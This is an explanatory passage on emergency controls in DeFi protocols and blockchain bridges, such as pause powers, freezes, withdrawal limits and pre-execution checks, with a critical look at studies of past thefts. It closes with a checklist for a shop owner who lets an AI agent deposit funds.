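| Authority | Cases | Typical time to contain | Average success score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-holders | 38 | About 30 minutes (median) | 38.0% |
| Councils | 9 | About 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Votes | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

The order of the times is believable, because getting more people to agree takes longer. But the clock starts at the first credible alert, so the figures leave out any time before someone noticed the problem, which was six days at Ronin. The table therefore gives *s* from the worst-loss estimate, but not *n*.

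The success scores are much weaker evidence. Elem and Talmon chose the 52 cases for the quality of their records, so the cases may not be typical. The figure for votes averages five scores, and several of those votes recovered money that somebody else had already frozen. For example, after thieves took $220 million from the exchange Cetus in May 2025, validators on the Sui blockchain froze $162 million of it. A vote then authorised its return, with 90.9 percent of the stake in favour. Elem and Talmon acknowledge that these cases are mixed.

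They also call councils the "sweet spot" between speed and trust. That conclusion is based on nine cases, and councils may have faced easier ones. In the Radiant case, the attack began at 15:46 and the council had contained it on all three chains by 17:40, after a loss of $50 million.

A vote is too slow to stop a theft in progress. When the lending protocol Compound mistakenly began giving out too many COMP tokens, its team had a fix, but the protocol's rules required a delay before any change. According to Dotcom, the team could only watch as more people exploited the error, and the total reached $147 million before the fix took effect. Some later returned the money.

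There is also a statistical problem with Elem and Talmon's claim that losses follow a power law, a curve in which a few enormous events dominate. They cite a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the distance between the data and the proposed curve, with a p-value below 0.001. In the test's usual form, a p-value this small means that such a large distance would be very unlikely if the curve were correct, so it counts against the power law. Their simpler finding, that fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80 percent of the losses, doesn't depend on the curve. It implies that an emergency power is most useful in the rare, very large theft.

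### Balancer's two kinds of pool

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from Balancer, an exchange protocol where thieves exploited a rounding error in November 2025. Some of its pools had a pause function that worked only for a fixed period after launch. Balancer designed them this way so that customers' money would eventually be in a contract nobody could interfere with.

The period for pausing the older pools, known as CSPv5, had run out, so the team could not stop the theft. The newer CSPv6 pools had a similar design but could still be paused. After monitoring software detected the attack, the team paused them and contained the loss.

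The comparison is imperfect because the thefts from some pools may have provided the warning that saved others. Still, the same team faced the same attack on the same day, and the main difference was whether it could pause a given pool.

Elem and Talmon conclude that the power to pause a protocol should expire only once the protocol has met set security goals, such as a mathematical proof that its code is correct or a long bug bounty program that finds no critical bugs. Time and several passed audits were evidently not enough to secure Balancer's code.

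### Freezing stolen tokens

It is too late to pause the protocol once a thief has the tokens, but some issuers, including those of USDC and USDT, can still freeze them. Dotcom notes that issuers and blockchains with this power are often reluctant to use it because of the legal consequences.

A freeze can also fail to stop a theft. Some of the Balancer thefts took place on the Sonic blockchain, whose developers froze the suspected attacker's addresses within two hours, but the attacker still got 78.5 percent of the money out. The freeze stopped only direct transfers, and the attacker had signed permits that let a different address move the tokens.

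StakeWise, another protocol affected by the Balancer theft, went further. Seven parties jointly controlled an emergency wallet that could destroy StakeWise's tokens and issue new ones. They destroyed the tokens in the thief's wallet and reissued them to an address under the community's control, recovering $20.7 million. The team then started a vote to give up this power. Giving it up would reassure customers who worry about someone destroying their own tokens, but it would also rule out a similar recovery in future.

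### Slowing a bridge before stopping it

Bridges hold large sums and rely on reports of what happened on another blockchain. Most either work normally or stop completely. In January 2026, You et al. proposed a bridge with a setting in between. It compares the value of its collateral with what it owes, and also checks for late messages and sudden price changes.

| Mode | Collateral divided by debt | What customers can do |
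|---|---|---|
| Normal | Above 1.15 | Use everything, for a deduction of 0.3 percent |
| Restricted | 1.05 to 1.15 | Withdraw within tighter limits, for a deduction of up to 5 percent |
| Halted | Below 1.05 | Withdraw nothing |

The deduction grows with the delay. In one example, a message that arrives 15 minutes late incurs a 2.65 percent deduction, so a customer moving $1,000 pays about $26.50 instead of $3. Unlike a full halt, this lets an honest customer in a hurry get most of the money out.

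In a simulation that replayed 18 months of market data, You and colleagues found that the design reduced the worst shortfall by 73 percent compared with an ordinary bridge. Some of the settings are unclear, and the paper gives both 60 minutes and 24 hours as the delay that triggers a halt. Late messages are also a poor signal of stolen keys, because a thief who holds enough keys can send a message on time. Against that thief, the design would have to rely mostly on its withdrawal limits.

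### How much a bridge limit could save

Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand (2026), in *Lessons Not Learned*, tested limits against real thefts. Their November study covers 72 bridge hacks from June 2021 to July 2026, with reported losses of $3.52 billion. If a token bucket covers every way out of the bridge and the attacker can't lift it, then:

loss ≤ min(*V*, *C*₀ + *r*Δ)

*V* is the value at risk, *C*₀ is the bucket's starting allowance, *r* is its refill rate, and Δ is the time taken to detect the attack and stop the bridge. This is the token bucket formula again, except that *V* cannot exceed the value held in the bridge.

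In their main test, Ahmadvand and colleagues assumed an allowance of $1 million that refills at $1 million a day, and a pause after one hour. No attack on the bridge's own contracts could then take more than about $1.04 million. In their model, these two controls reduce total losses by a factor of 28.6, to $123 million. The April 2026 theft from KelpDAO's bridge would have cost $1.04 million instead of $292 million.

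Adding their other controls, such as requiring more independent signers, reduces the total 105-fold, to $33 million. That figure deserves more caution because they drew up these controls after studying the same hacks, and they assumed in their model that each control works as designed.

The result also depends on a very tight limit. For a bridge as large as Ronin, $1 million a day is less than 0.2 percent of what the thieves took, and honest customers might use it up early in the day. The study's scoring system gives its highest score to a limit of 5 percent of the bridge's holdings per day. At Ronin, that would have let out roughly $31 million, still about 95 percent less than the actual loss.

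With a $5 million allowance and a full day to stop the bridge, the overall reduction falls from 105-fold to 18-fold, which would still be a large improvement. The study doesn't measure how many legitimate transfers the limits would block. Provenance's *x/ibcratelimit*, the documentation for a similar limit, warns that heavy deposits or withdrawals may interrupt transfers in one direction.

An attacker who can change a contract's rules can remove its outflow limit before stealing the funds. In four of the seven hacks with known timing, the theft came within an hour after a change such as a new owner or new code. At the DIMO bridge, it came 24 seconds after. Ahmadvand and colleagues therefore want a 48-hour delay on such changes, to leave time to use the emergency stop before they take effect.

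### Rejecting a transaction before it runs

A pause comes after something has gone wrong. Some newer systems check each transaction before it takes effect, against a list of states that the protocol's developers have decided should never occur. For example, the lending protocol Euler has a rule that a single transaction can't leave a healthy account unable to cover its loans.

On some blockchains, a computer called a *sequencer* decides the order of transactions. The Linea blockchain added the Phylax Credible Layer to its sequencer in January 2026. With this layer, the sequencer first simulates each transaction and drops any that would break a protocol's rule, before any money moves.

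This can stop even a theft that takes a single transaction, which no pause can do. Elem and Talmon say the system has "zero false positives by construction", but this is true only in the sense that it blocks nothing the rules allow. A badly written rule can still forbid something legitimate. The system also doesn't help against a theft that no rule describes, or one by someone who uses a stolen key to make transactions that look normal.

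Klas runs similar checks outside the blockchain, on a copy of the protocol's records that updates about four times a second. Suppose a bug lets a thief create shares in a fund without paying for them. Each withdrawal looks valid, but the total number of shares no longer matches the fund's assets. The software detects the mismatch and pauses the fund. The thief keeps whatever they withdrew before the pause, but the outflow limit keeps that amount small. Klas lets software trigger a pause because the team can undo a mistaken one, but leaves cancelling claims to people.

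### When the pause is the danger

Critics of these powers object that whoever holds them could use them outside emergencies to freeze a rival's money, satisfy political pressure or hold customers to ransom. Elem and Talmon cite a survey of 166 blockchains in which 16 had working functions for freezing funds, and another 19 could have added them with small changes. Some customers prefer protocols such as Liquity, whose team gave itself no power to change or disable its contracts.

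The danger of giving a key the power to pause a contract depends on what else the key can do. If a thief steals a key that can only pause, the shop may lose access to its $10,000 until someone restores the service. If the same key can also replace the contract's code, the thief can take the deposit. Ahmadvand and colleagues count ten bridge hacks, costing $176 million, in which someone stole or misused a key with powers of that kind. The case against combining powers in one key is therefore stronger than the case against the pause itself.

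A pause with no end is harmful too. Ahmadvand and colleagues mark down any bridge that can stay paused indefinitely with no way for customers to withdraw their funds, because to them this amounts to a refusal to pay. A pause that lapses after, say, three days unless a larger group renews it would limit the harm from a stolen key while leaving time to fix most bugs.

For an ordinary depositor, a protocol with a narrow, expiring pause seems safer than one with none, because a wrongful pause usually only delays access to funds, while a theft that nobody can stop may take all of them. The trade-off could be different for someone who mainly fears a government or the protocol's own team.

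Before letting the agent deposit anything, the shop's owner should find out:

- who can pause the protocol, and whether the same people can change its code
- how long a pause can last, and whether customers can leave during it
- how much can leave in a day, and whether the limit covers every way out
- how long a change to the code or the limits has to wait

The owner should also cap deposits. If the agent may put at most $2,000 into any one protocol, a complete theft there costs the shop no more than $2,000, even if the protocol's own controls fail. The wallet should let the agent deposit only with approved protocols and withdraw only to the shop's own account. The owner should keep the money for the week's orders out of these protocols, so that the shop can still buy bread if one of them pauses withdrawals.
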